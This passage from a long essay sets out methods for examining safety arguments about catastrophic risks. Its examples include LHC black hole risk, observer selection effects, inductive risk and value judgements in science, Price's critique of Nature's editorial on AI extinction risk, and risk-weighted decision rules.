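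*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) recounts how the safety argument about black holes has changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could make them. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that theorists predict but no experiment has confirmed. A pioneer of that theory questioned it the following year, and CERN commissioned a new study. Within five years, one safety argument had failed and its successor had come into doubt, so it is hard to believe that such arguments fail only one time in a million. Johnson does not conclude that the collider is dangerous, and replacing a weak argument with a stronger one is good practice.

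Ord gives a further reason for doubt in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a 2008 Uehiro Centre blog post. Physicists already know that their theories do not properly combine relativity with quantum mechanics, and the LHC's safety depends on processes where both matter.

Ord and colleagues then ask what values would make the risk acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would tolerate at most *l* expected deaths from running the machine, then 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) must be no more than *l*. The second term of the formula can't exceed P(X), so

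P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ *l* / (6.5 × 10⁹).

With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the right-hand side is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues think it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and they conclude that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

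Ord and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and there is a case for giving it a small value. Most mistakes in the safety report would leave the world as safe as before, because disaster would also require nature to have the particular properties that the critics feared. This could well bring the figure below 0.15 per cent, but somebody has to make that case, as Ord and colleagues asked.

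### How independent arguments help

A second argument reduces the doubt if it could hold even when the first fails. CERN's 2008 study, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, has three layers of argument. The first is that black holes would decay, according to several different physical theories. The second applies if that is wrong. A black hole that kept its electric charge would stop inside the Earth, so cosmic rays would already have left some there, and the Earth has survived. Only black holes that lost their charge could pass harmlessly through the Earth when made by cosmic rays and still be dangerous when made by a collider, and physicists think that a black hole unable to decay could not lose its charge either.

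If both of these arguments fail, the third concerns how fast a black hole would grow. On some assumptions, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. On the others, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that quickly destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense remnants of dead stars. Astronomers still see old ones intact. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the doubt left by the one before.

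Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how to combine the doubt left by two arguments in safety engineering. If one argument leaves 5 per cent doubt and an independent one leaves 10 per cent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 per cent. But if the arguments share their weaknesses, so that the stronger already covers everything the weaker does, the doubt stays at 5 per cent. They suggest calculating the result under different assumptions about the overlap, and investigating further if the assumptions make a significant difference.

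Safety arguments often share weaknesses. Giddings and Mangano's second and third layers, for example, both depend on what cosmic rays do. If three arguments each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. If all three also relied on an assumption that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of them all failing would be about a thousand times higher. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a software system that engineers had both tested and formally verified. In one plausible case, the second argument cut the doubt to a third. In others, a second argument that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it, though they take no position on whether this happens with real experts.

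Adding separate arguments for a conclusion can raise confidence in it, but adding steps to a single argument lowers that confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system would not give dangerous help to cyberattackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To have 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in components that involve judgements about the future.

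### Objections to the correction

Some object that extra uncertainty should be able to lower an estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree, and say the correction raises the estimate in their examples only because they chose cases where the reported probability is tiny. P(X) is a weighted average of P(X|A) and P(X|not A), so it always lies between the two. When P(X|A) is one in a billion, almost any value for P(X|not A) will be higher. When the reported probability of disaster is close to one, the same formula lowers the estimate. It can also lower a small estimate if the analysts were so pessimistic that their mistakes probably exaggerated the danger.

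A more serious difficulty is that the inputs are guesses. In the table, only P(X|not A) varies, while the reported probability is fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

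The adjusted probability ranges from one hundred thousand times the reported figure to no change. Ord and colleagues reply that even crude inputs can change how people see a calculation. They also apply the method to their own reasoning. If there were a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning was wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the reported one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million. This answers doubts about the method, but it assumes that one in a million is the right result if the method works, so it does not answer someone who rejects the value they chose for P(X|not A).

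Mangano objected at a conference in Oxford in 2008 that he could apply a 1 in 1,000 chance "to everything". In *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Reason magazine's account of the meeting, Ord replies that the analysis is only for experiments that threaten human survival. When Reason's correspondent asked for another example, Ord could not think of one. The paper's answer is better. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. But physicists had described ways that switching on the LHC might be worse than leaving it off.

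In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) separates established probabilities, which come from sound principles and recorded frequencies, from "fictive" ones, which people derive from assumptions they cannot check. He thinks it would be folly to act on fictive probabilities. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to ban an experiment merely because something unknown might happen. But it also applies to anyone who is reassured by a calculated probability of one in a billion for an event that has never happened.

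### The argument from a clean record

People often reply to a calculated danger that nothing has happened so far. How much this proves depends on the length of the record. There has been no nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the United States stopped being the only nuclear power. Assume that the annual risk *r* has been constant over those 77 years and that the years are independent. The probability of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)⁷⁷. The highest risk that the record does not exclude at the 95 per cent level is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

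*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 per cent a year.

| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without a nuclear war | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The record is thus compatible with very different futures. It doubles the odds that the risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, which is modest evidence. The calculation does not show that the true risk has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3.8 per cent, because that conclusion also requires a view of how likely the different levels of risk were before anyone looked at the record.

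Both assumptions are doubtful. Arsenals, leaders and warning systems have changed greatly since 1949, and a few crises may account for most of the danger. If there had been ten equally dangerous, independent crises, a risk of up to 26 per cent in each would pass the same test. An examiner can learn more from smaller events. Ord and colleagues point out that if a risk estimate also predicts how often lesser accidents happen, people can check that prediction against experience.

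### Histories that have observers

Survivors could record a nuclear war, but some catastrophes, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to record them. Anyone who examines the world's history will therefore find that observers have survived so far, however dangerous the world is. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories contain anyone to observe them.

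The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that cosmic disasters are rare. Vacuum decay, for example, might typically sterilise a region of space every 10,000 years, and the Earth might just have been very lucky.

To avoid the bias, they look for evidence that could have turned out differently without killing the observers. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This limits how probable most of the scenarios can be, but not vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

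For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, most regions of space would be destroyed early, and most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t*, and τ the average time between catastrophes. The formation dates that observers see then follow a distribution proportional to

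*f*(*t*) × e^(−*t*/τ).

The smaller τ is, the more this favours early formation dates and the more surprising the Earth's late formation becomes. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence and below 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent. They round this to at most one catastrophe per billion years. Assuming that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, they put the annual risk from colliders below 10⁻¹².

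Kent's reply to the first version, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, showed that the formation date cannot be used to estimate the risk of most disasters. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so a high rate of impacts would not favour planets that formed early. The revised paper acknowledges Kent's corrections and uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before its planets formed. Kent also criticised the factor of a thousand. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, the factor is only ten, and nobody had shown that the probability that those assumptions were right was small compared with 10⁻¹². The paper was meant to repair an earlier safety argument, but it had the same problem that Ord and colleagues describe.

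*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to asteroids and supervolcanoes. It argues that historical records systematically understate how often such events occur if they can wipe out observers. In its main example, each period has a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives an eruption 10 per cent of the time. Only 1 in 11 of the periods that life survives contains an eruption (0.05 ÷ 0.55), so survivors would see eruptions 5.5 times less often than they happen.

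Thomas (2024) accepts this arithmetic in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* but argues that it leaves out the most important evidence. If eruptions were so common and so deadly, life would almost certainly not have survived many periods. Its long survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. The two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide.

Thomas uses an imaginary Martian to argue that humans can treat the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. The Martian studies the Earth's history from a safe distance and could have found a dead planet, so for her its survival is plainly such evidence. A human historian knows the same facts, and Thomas holds that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what other evidence they could have had. The opposing intuition comes from cases such as a researcher who looks for centenarians and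 finds, unsurprisingly, that none of them died young. Thomas replies that the Earth's survival can also resemble a group chosen in youth whose members all reach 100, which would be evidence that their risk of dying young was low.

The disagreement is about whether observers should take their own existence as given or treat it as evidence. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute the underlying principles. His case is stronger for a person who knows how long life has lasted, because leaving that fact out discards relevant evidence. Counting all the evidence in Tegmark and Bostrom's model even strengthens their result, excluding values of τ below about 4.5 billion years at the 95 per cent level.

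The dispute makes little practical difference for nuclear war. Tegmark and Bostrom's limits do not apply to disasters that people cause, and a war that left survivors would appear in the record whichever side is right. If Thomas is wrong, the clean record is even weaker evidence about wars that would kill everyone, and the 3.8 per cent limit was already weak.

### When there is no defensible number

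Sometimes any single figure would be made up, but avoiding numbers altogether is also risky because vague words can hide disagreements. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also warn against false precision, citing the risk figures that NASA managers relied on before the loss of the shuttle Challenger. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put defensible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so could expose weaknesses in a safety argument and improve it.

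It is often more honest to state a probability as a range than as a single figure. According to a correction in Reason, Ord put the chance of disaster from switching on the LHC at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The examiner can compare this range with the break-even probability. If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as success would be good, the whole range passes, because it lies below the break-even probability of 1 in 1,001. At ten million times as bad, the whole range fails. The examiner needs a narrower range only if the break-even probability falls inside it, as it does at a hundred thousand times as bad.

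Scenarios set out what would have to be true for a catastrophe to happen, instead of estimating how likely it is. For a black hole from the LHC to destroy the Earth, the collisions would have to produce one, and it would have to survive, lose its charge and grow quickly. There would also have to be a reason why white dwarfs had not been destroyed in the same way. Physicists can examine each of these conditions separately. The method works less well when the experiment itself is meant to show whether a condition holds, as Johnson notes of Hawking radiation, and it cannot cover a danger that nobody has imagined. Johnson proposes that courts use qualitative reasoning in such cases instead of a calculated probability.

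The examiner can also work backwards from the verdict to the conditions that would reverse it, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. At the same limit of 1,000 expected deaths, someone who accepts the verdict and puts the chance of a flaw in the safety argument at 1 in 100 must also believe that, if there is a flaw, the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 65,000. They can see this without knowing the true probability, and a critic can ask them to defend that belief.

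## Finding the value judgements in the standard of proof

An examiner who has tested a probability still doesn't know whether it is low enough to count as safe. In 1946 Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called it unreasonable to expect a nuclear explosion to ignite the air, but they did not say how small the chance had to be to make that expectation unreasonable. Many philosophers of science think where to set that threshold is partly a moral question, because the answer depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

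### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. Other writers had already pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their own preferences into the laboratory. Rudner thought these points weak. A critic can reply that the choice of problem comes before the research, and that good scientists try to keep their preferences out of it. His own argument concerns a step inside the research itself:

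1. Scientists, in their capacity as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore, scientists make value judgements in their capacity as scientists.

Rudner compares checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with checking that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The drug check requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill someone. He then asks how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required for the hypothesis that the first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question at all. He wrote this six years before Buck published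 Compton's supposed limit. The 1946 report contains no such probability, so his question is still worth asking.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the possibility of error "inductive risk", as Douglas (2000) recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Hempel observed that a scientist can accept or reject a hypothesis, and be right or wrong either way. Nobody can write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without first deciding how good or bad each of the four outcomes is. He also insisted that values are never evidence. For example, wanting a drug to be harmless doesn't show that it is, but the harm it could do is a good reason to test it again.

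### How strong is strong enough?

Rudner gave no formula, but the break-even formula supplies one if the cost of a needless halt takes the place of the benefit. Suppose that accepting "it is safe" means going ahead and rejecting it means halting. Let p be the probability that the activity is unsafe, L the cost of a catastrophe that a halt would have prevented, and H the cost of halting an activity that was safe after all. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting "it is safe" then makes sense only if pL, the expected cost of going ahead, is no more than (1 − p)H, the expected cost of halting. That gives

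p ≤ H/(H + L).

The word "safe" hides a comparison here between how bad it is to miss a danger and how bad it is to halt needlessly. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit on the probability of danger is one half. A limit of 5 per cent suits a case where missing the danger is 19 times as bad as halting needlessly, since 1/(1 + 19) is 1/20.

If a missed catastrophe is a million times as bad as a needless halt, the limit is 1 in 1,000,001. Suppose the experts start with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the activity is unsafe, and have a test that detects 99 per cent of real dangers and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. The experts can then be 99.999 per cent sure the activity is safe, which would be ample in most fields. Yet the expected harm from going ahead is still about ten times the expected harm from halting. The experts need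 a second clean test, independent of the first, to bring the chance down to about 1 in 10 million, which is below the limit.

Someone who calls a halt after the first test may therefore think the activity is almost certainly safe, just as a juror may vote to acquit a defendant they think is probably guilty. A critic who proves that the danger is unlikely has not yet shown that the halt was a mistake.

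The formula also assumes that going ahead and halting are the only options. In practice, it is usually also possible to wait for another test. Waiting normally sacrifices less than giving up, so going ahead without that test requires stronger evidence than it would if the only alternative were to abandon the project.

### Choices made before the verdict

Rudner places the value judgement at the end of research, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas finds similar judgements earlier, in how researchers choose a method, classify their evidence and interpret it. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer.

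Researchers who give dioxin to rats need a standard for deciding whether extra tumours result from the dose or from chance. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. The usual 5 per cent significance level means that a harmless chemical will trigger a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time, but it doesn't limit how often the study will miss a real danger. Only a larger or better study reduces both errors, and Douglas puts the cost of a two-year study of 200 rats at about $3 million.

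Such a study typically has 50 rats at each dose. If a dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would show no extra cancers about 60 per cent of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6. A finding of no significant effect is therefore weak reassurance for a population of millions.

How scientists classify the evidence can matter just as much. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that became central to dioxin regulation. A pathologist re-examined the same liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980. In 1990 seven pathologists examined them again at the request of the paper industry, using a newer classification scheme. The table shows the number of rats classified as having liver tumours in each evaluation.

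| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose, the 1980 count is three times the 1990 count. The table shows how much room there was for judgement, though it doesn't prove that anybody was biased, since the new scheme may account for some of the fall. The seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms and miss some cancers. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly, but at the two higher doses they could see other liver damage on the slides, and those doses also produced the most borderline cases. After the 1990 evaluation, Maine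 relaxed its dioxin rules.

Researchers then had to choose a model. Some toxicologists assume that every poison has a dose below which it is harmless. Others assume that dioxin resembles radiation, where any dose carries some chance of cancer. The rat data fit both assumptions. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set acceptable dioxin levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

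Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, where a value is itself the reason for a choice, from an indirect role, where it helps settle how much doubt to tolerate. For Douglas, ethics may directly rule out an experiment on people without their consent, but values should have only the indirect role inside scientific reasoning, so that researchers don't read the answer they want into their data. The pessimistic assumptions in the atmospheric ignition report fit the indirect role, since they made a false alarm more likely and a missed catastrophe less likely.

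She allows that scientists can ignore the consequences of error when they have virtually no chance of being wrong, just as people ignore the chance of being hit by a meteorite. This exception needs care in catastrophic cases, because when one mistake is a million times as bad as the other, a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the worse one sounds like virtually none but is ten times too high to ignore.

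Douglas's analysis suggests several questions to ask of a risk report:

- What would happen if people relied on its main claim and the claim was wrong? What would happen if they rejected the claim and it was right?
- If the evidence is inconclusive, does the activity go ahead or stop?
- Could the tests have detected a danger as small as the one that matters?
- Who classified the ambiguous data, and could they tell which conclusion each classification would favour?
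- Which other plausible models did the analysts consider, and would any of them change the verdict?
- Why did the analysts stop looking when they did?
- Do the doubtful choices all lean the same way? Five choices that each halve the estimated risk will together make it 32 times smaller.

When a choice looks doubtful, the examiner can repeat the calculation with the alternative. The choice is harmless unless the verdict changes, in which case someone needs to defend it by explaining why one error would be worse than the other.

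### Can scientists leave the judgement to others?

Many philosophers reply that scientists should keep out of such matters. Dressel's *Inductive risk* defines this position, the value-free ideal, as the norm that scientists should, as much as possible, avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements when making genuinely scientific choices. The ideal has a political motive as well as a scientific one. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that in a democracy collective goals should be set by elected institutions, not by a handful of experts who build their own values into the findings.

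Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The same probability of active virus could be low enough for the monkeys but too high for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch good or bad will fail one of them. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply the right threshold.

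Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and needs a standard of proof for that hypothesis too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that Rudner's point was one of the most serious difficulties for his position.

MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, thinks that analysts can include doubt about a probability in the probability itself. Someone who gives equal weight to estimates of one in a million and one in a thousand should report the average, about 1 in 2,000. Ord and colleagues use the same arithmetic to allow for flawed arguments. But an analyst still has to decide which doubts to include, and in their example omitting one doubt changed the answer a thousandfold.

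Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, concedes that critics were right to attack Rudner's original argument, and repairs it. Her version assumes only that advisers must communicate their results in some particular form. Suppose an adviser has to describe a danger as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" and her opinion falls near the boundary. She must choose between risking needless alarm with the first term and complacency with the second. Steele also relies on the difference between private and public decisions. A scientist may have a degree of belief without choosing it, but publishing a figure for others to act on is a decision with consequences.

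According to Douglas, Isaac Levi (not the Levi who criticised the search for missing premises) wanted scientists to decide what to accept using epistemic values alone. A physicist could then accept a theory because it is reliable and explains a great deal, without considering what engineers might do with it. This is reasonable for research with no foreseeable use, but it is harder to apply to a safety report, which exists to help somebody decide whether to go ahead. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong.

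### Hedged claims and formal analysis

Betz thinks scientists can avoid this value judgement by weakening their claims until the evidence clearly supports them. They can say, for example, "we have not been able to rule this out". His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors. If the evidence doesn't support a probability, they can give a range, and if it doesn't support a range, an order of magnitude. If it doesn't support even that, they report that the process is poorly understood. Betz argues that such statements can be as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic, so officials can rely on them without anyone having to weigh the consequences of error.

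*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* offers a related defence, proposing that scientific claims should count in public justification only if they rest on shared standards of evaluation. This favours hedging whenever the unhedged claim depends on standards that many people reject.

Hedging works well for most policy advice, but it is less satisfactory for catastrophes. Betz sets aside, as irrelevant in practice, the possibility that scientists have all made a simple calculation mistake despite repeated checks. But as Ord and colleagues showed, that kind of mistake may account for nearly all the danger when the claimed probability is one in a billion. A very cautious statement also does not help with the decision. "We cannot rule out disaster" is true of almost any new experiment, and an official who hears it will probably fall back on the default, so the choice of default functions as a standard of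 proof.

MacGillivray proposes confining value judgements to the decision analysis. Risk assessors would estimate the consequences of each option as accurately as they can and state the uncertainty, and decision-makers would then apply explicit values to the results. He argues that the harm an error does depends on how people use the estimate. Overestimating a flood risk has different consequences if the government resettles a town than if it improves the evacuation plan, so no single adjustment to the estimate can suit both. He also complains that philosophers tend to treat excessive regulation as harmful only to industry. Strict drug testing, for example, can harm patients who urgently need the drug.

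Keeping the two tasks apart also avoids counting severity twice. This happens if an assessor raises a probability tenfold because the catastrophe would be severe, and the decision-maker then multiplies that probability by an enormous loss. Analysts who make pessimistic assumptions can prevent this by labelling the result a risk bound, so that nobody mistakes it for an estimate.

In their reply, *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) agree that philosophers have often used an oversimplified picture of regulation, but they deny that formal methods remove the value judgements. An analyst who runs several models must still decide which models to run, how many to run, which data to trust and when to stop. There is always a trade-off between saying something informative and avoiding error, and no formula determines how to make it.

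Parker raises a different doubt in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, arguing that values need not settle a choice that the evidence leaves open. For example, climate scientists may add one process to a model before another because they already have the code for it. This is a good objection to the claim that moral or political values explain every such choice, though Parker says it only limits their influence and doesn't eliminate it. It offers less reassurance to the people at risk, because a choice made for convenience can lead scientists to miss a danger just as easily as any other choice.

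As for democracy, Hicks and colleagues reply that scientists need not use their own values. They could use those that elected officials have endorsed, those in a regulator's legal mandate, or those that emerge from consulting the people affected. Hicks and colleagues compare this with research on human subjects, where ethics training, guidelines and review boards support individual judgement.

Stamenkovic (2023) takes a middle position in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, arguing that scientists should minimise the influence of such values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to eliminate it. This is the most workable standard for verdicts on catastrophic risk. An open calculation is better than a bare assurance of safety, as Jeffrey and MacGillivray argue, but their critics rightly point out that it will still contain choices that can be justified only by a view about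 how bad each possible error would be. The people who made those choices should identify them.

### *Nature* and the danger from AI

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accused the editors of ignoring a basic rule of safety. Price (2023) sums up the rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously.

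He builds on Douglas's later work, which contrasts hospitals with courts. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. Unequal costs of error justify unequal burdens of proof. Price's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Some leading AI scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, have warned that AI could threaten human survival.
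2. Wrongly dismissing the warning would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously.
3. [Anyone who dismisses such a warning must therefore have very strong grounds for thinking it mistaken.]
4. *Nature*'s editors had no such grounds.
5. Therefore, they should not have dismissed it.

Price takes no side on whether the danger is real. He objects that the editors wrote of "fearmongering narratives" and questioned the motives behind them, though they could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out with the certainty required.

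Price uses commercial aviation to give a rough idea of that certainty. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. It is crude partly because an air crash kills hundreds of people at most, and partly because nothing in AI development clearly corresponds to a single flight.

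An examiner should first ask which claim the editors accepted. The passages Price quotes are mostly about the effects of talking about extinction. The editorial says such talk distracts from present harms and helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. A charitable reader could take the editors to mean that present harms deserve more attention, not that AI will never cause a catastrophe. Price's criticism is weaker against that claim but still has some force. How much attention a danger deserves depends on its probability as well as its severity, so ranking present harms above extinction also requires evidence about how probable extinction is. Price adds that nobody has to choose between them, because good regulation of AI must deal with both kinds of risk.

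The standard of proof also depends on what taking a risk "seriously" involves. Suppose a halt is a thousand times as bad as an inquiry, the catastrophe is again a million times as bad as a halt, and the inquiry would prevent one in ten such catastrophes. The catastrophe is then a billion times as bad as the inquiry, so the inquiry is worthwhile if p × 0.1 × 10⁹ is at least 1, which means a probability of at least 1 in 100 million. Halting is worthwhile only above about 1 in a million. The probability needed to justify investigating a danger can thus be far lower than the probability needed to justify stopping the activity. Price's argument has to meet only the lower standard, because he asks for a research community that studies short-term and long-term risks together and does not argue that AI development should stop.

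Price's standard may be impossible to meet. Airlines can support a figure of one in 10 million because they operate tens of millions of flights a year. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, so no expert could currently show that the danger is that small, even if it is. Price accepts much of this. He says that those who would set the concern aside bear an exceedingly high burden, and that they should ask how likely they are to be wrong. But the same demand would make a badly supported warning as hard to dismiss as a well-supported one, provided the imagined disaster was large enough.

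Price discusses the objection that if tiny probabilities count, the principle might forbid almost everything. This is usually called "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems a reason to hand over one's wallet. Price calls this a reasonable point and gives two answers. First, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. Second, the objection does not apply to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

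The second answer is sound if the claimed probabilities are. At a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, "it is safe" fails the test whenever a missed catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as a needless halt, so the loss need not be astronomical. But the argument depends on the 1 per cent estimate, which deserves as much scrutiny as a reassuring estimate of one in a billion. Price points out that such figures are often imprecise and disputed, and that people who cannot avoid a choice have to use them anyway.

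Relying on expertise lets us dismiss a warning from a stranger in the street. It helps less when the experts disagree, and Price acknowledges that the AI debate has major figures on both sides. Neither answer helps with a danger that competent experts agree is possible but to which they assign a probability of one in a trillion. Whether anyone may ignore a probability that small, however great the loss, depends on the decision rule.

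## Identifying the decision rule

Two committees can agree on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and still reach opposite verdicts because they use different decision rules. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the rule matters. The examiner holds the evidence fixed, changes the rule or one of its settings, and notes which changes reverse the verdict. If all the plausible rules lead to the same verdict, there is no need to argue over which is right. Otherwise, the people who reached the verdict should be able to defend the rule they used.

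Suppose an option has a 0.0006 probability of catastrophe. It gains 1 over the baseline if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if catastrophe occurs. The baseline carries no risk and has a value of zero. The option is acceptable under two of four common decision rules and unacceptable under the other two.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.9994 × 1 − 0.0006 × 1,000 ≈ +0.40 | Accept |
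| Risk-weighted expected utility, with r(x) = x² | −1,000 + 0.9994² × 1,001 ≈ −0.20 | Reject |
| Maximin | Worst outcome is −1,000, against 0 for the baseline | Reject |
| De minimis threshold of 1 in 1,000 | 0.0006 counts as zero, which leaves a sure gain of 1 | Accept |

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that probabilities and utilities are not enough to determine a rational choice. People also differ in how much they care about the worse possibilities compared with the better ones, and she thinks a wide range of such attitudes is reasonable. Her *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) summarises a rule that allows for this, called risk-weighted expected utility.

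The calculation starts from the worst outcome, since the chooser will get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. With only two outcomes, the value of an option is

u(worst) + r(x) × [u(best) − u(worst)],

where x is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r never falls as x rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(x) = x², which reduces the weight of any improvement that is less than certain. In the example, squaring turns 0.9994 into about 0.9988. This looks like a trivial change, but it applies to a difference of 1,001 between the two outcomes, so it lowers the total by 0.6 and makes it negative.

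Squaring in effect doubles the weight on the catastrophe, from 0.0006 to about 0.0012. More generally, if r(x) = xᵏ, the option passes when

p ≤ 1 − [L/(B + L)]^(1/k).

With k = 1, this is the familiar break-even probability of 1 in 1,001. With k = 2, it is about 1 in 2,000. The verdict on the example changes when k reaches about 1.67, so an examiner can ask whether the decision-makers are more cautious than that without knowing exactly how cautious they are.

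The case for the rule is strongest when a choice comes only once. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) compares a series of coin tosses, each paying ten dollars or nothing, with the same number of sure payments of four dollars. Over many rounds the tosses will almost certainly average close to five dollars each, so nearly everyone should prefer them, but someone offered a single toss may reasonably take the four dollars instead. Nobody can average out an extinction over many attempts, so one of the usual reasons for following expected utility does not apply.

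Decisions about catastrophe also impose risks on other people, whose attitudes to risk the decision-makers may not know. Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for a stranger should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much as the better half, but not much more, which corresponds roughly to k = 2.5.

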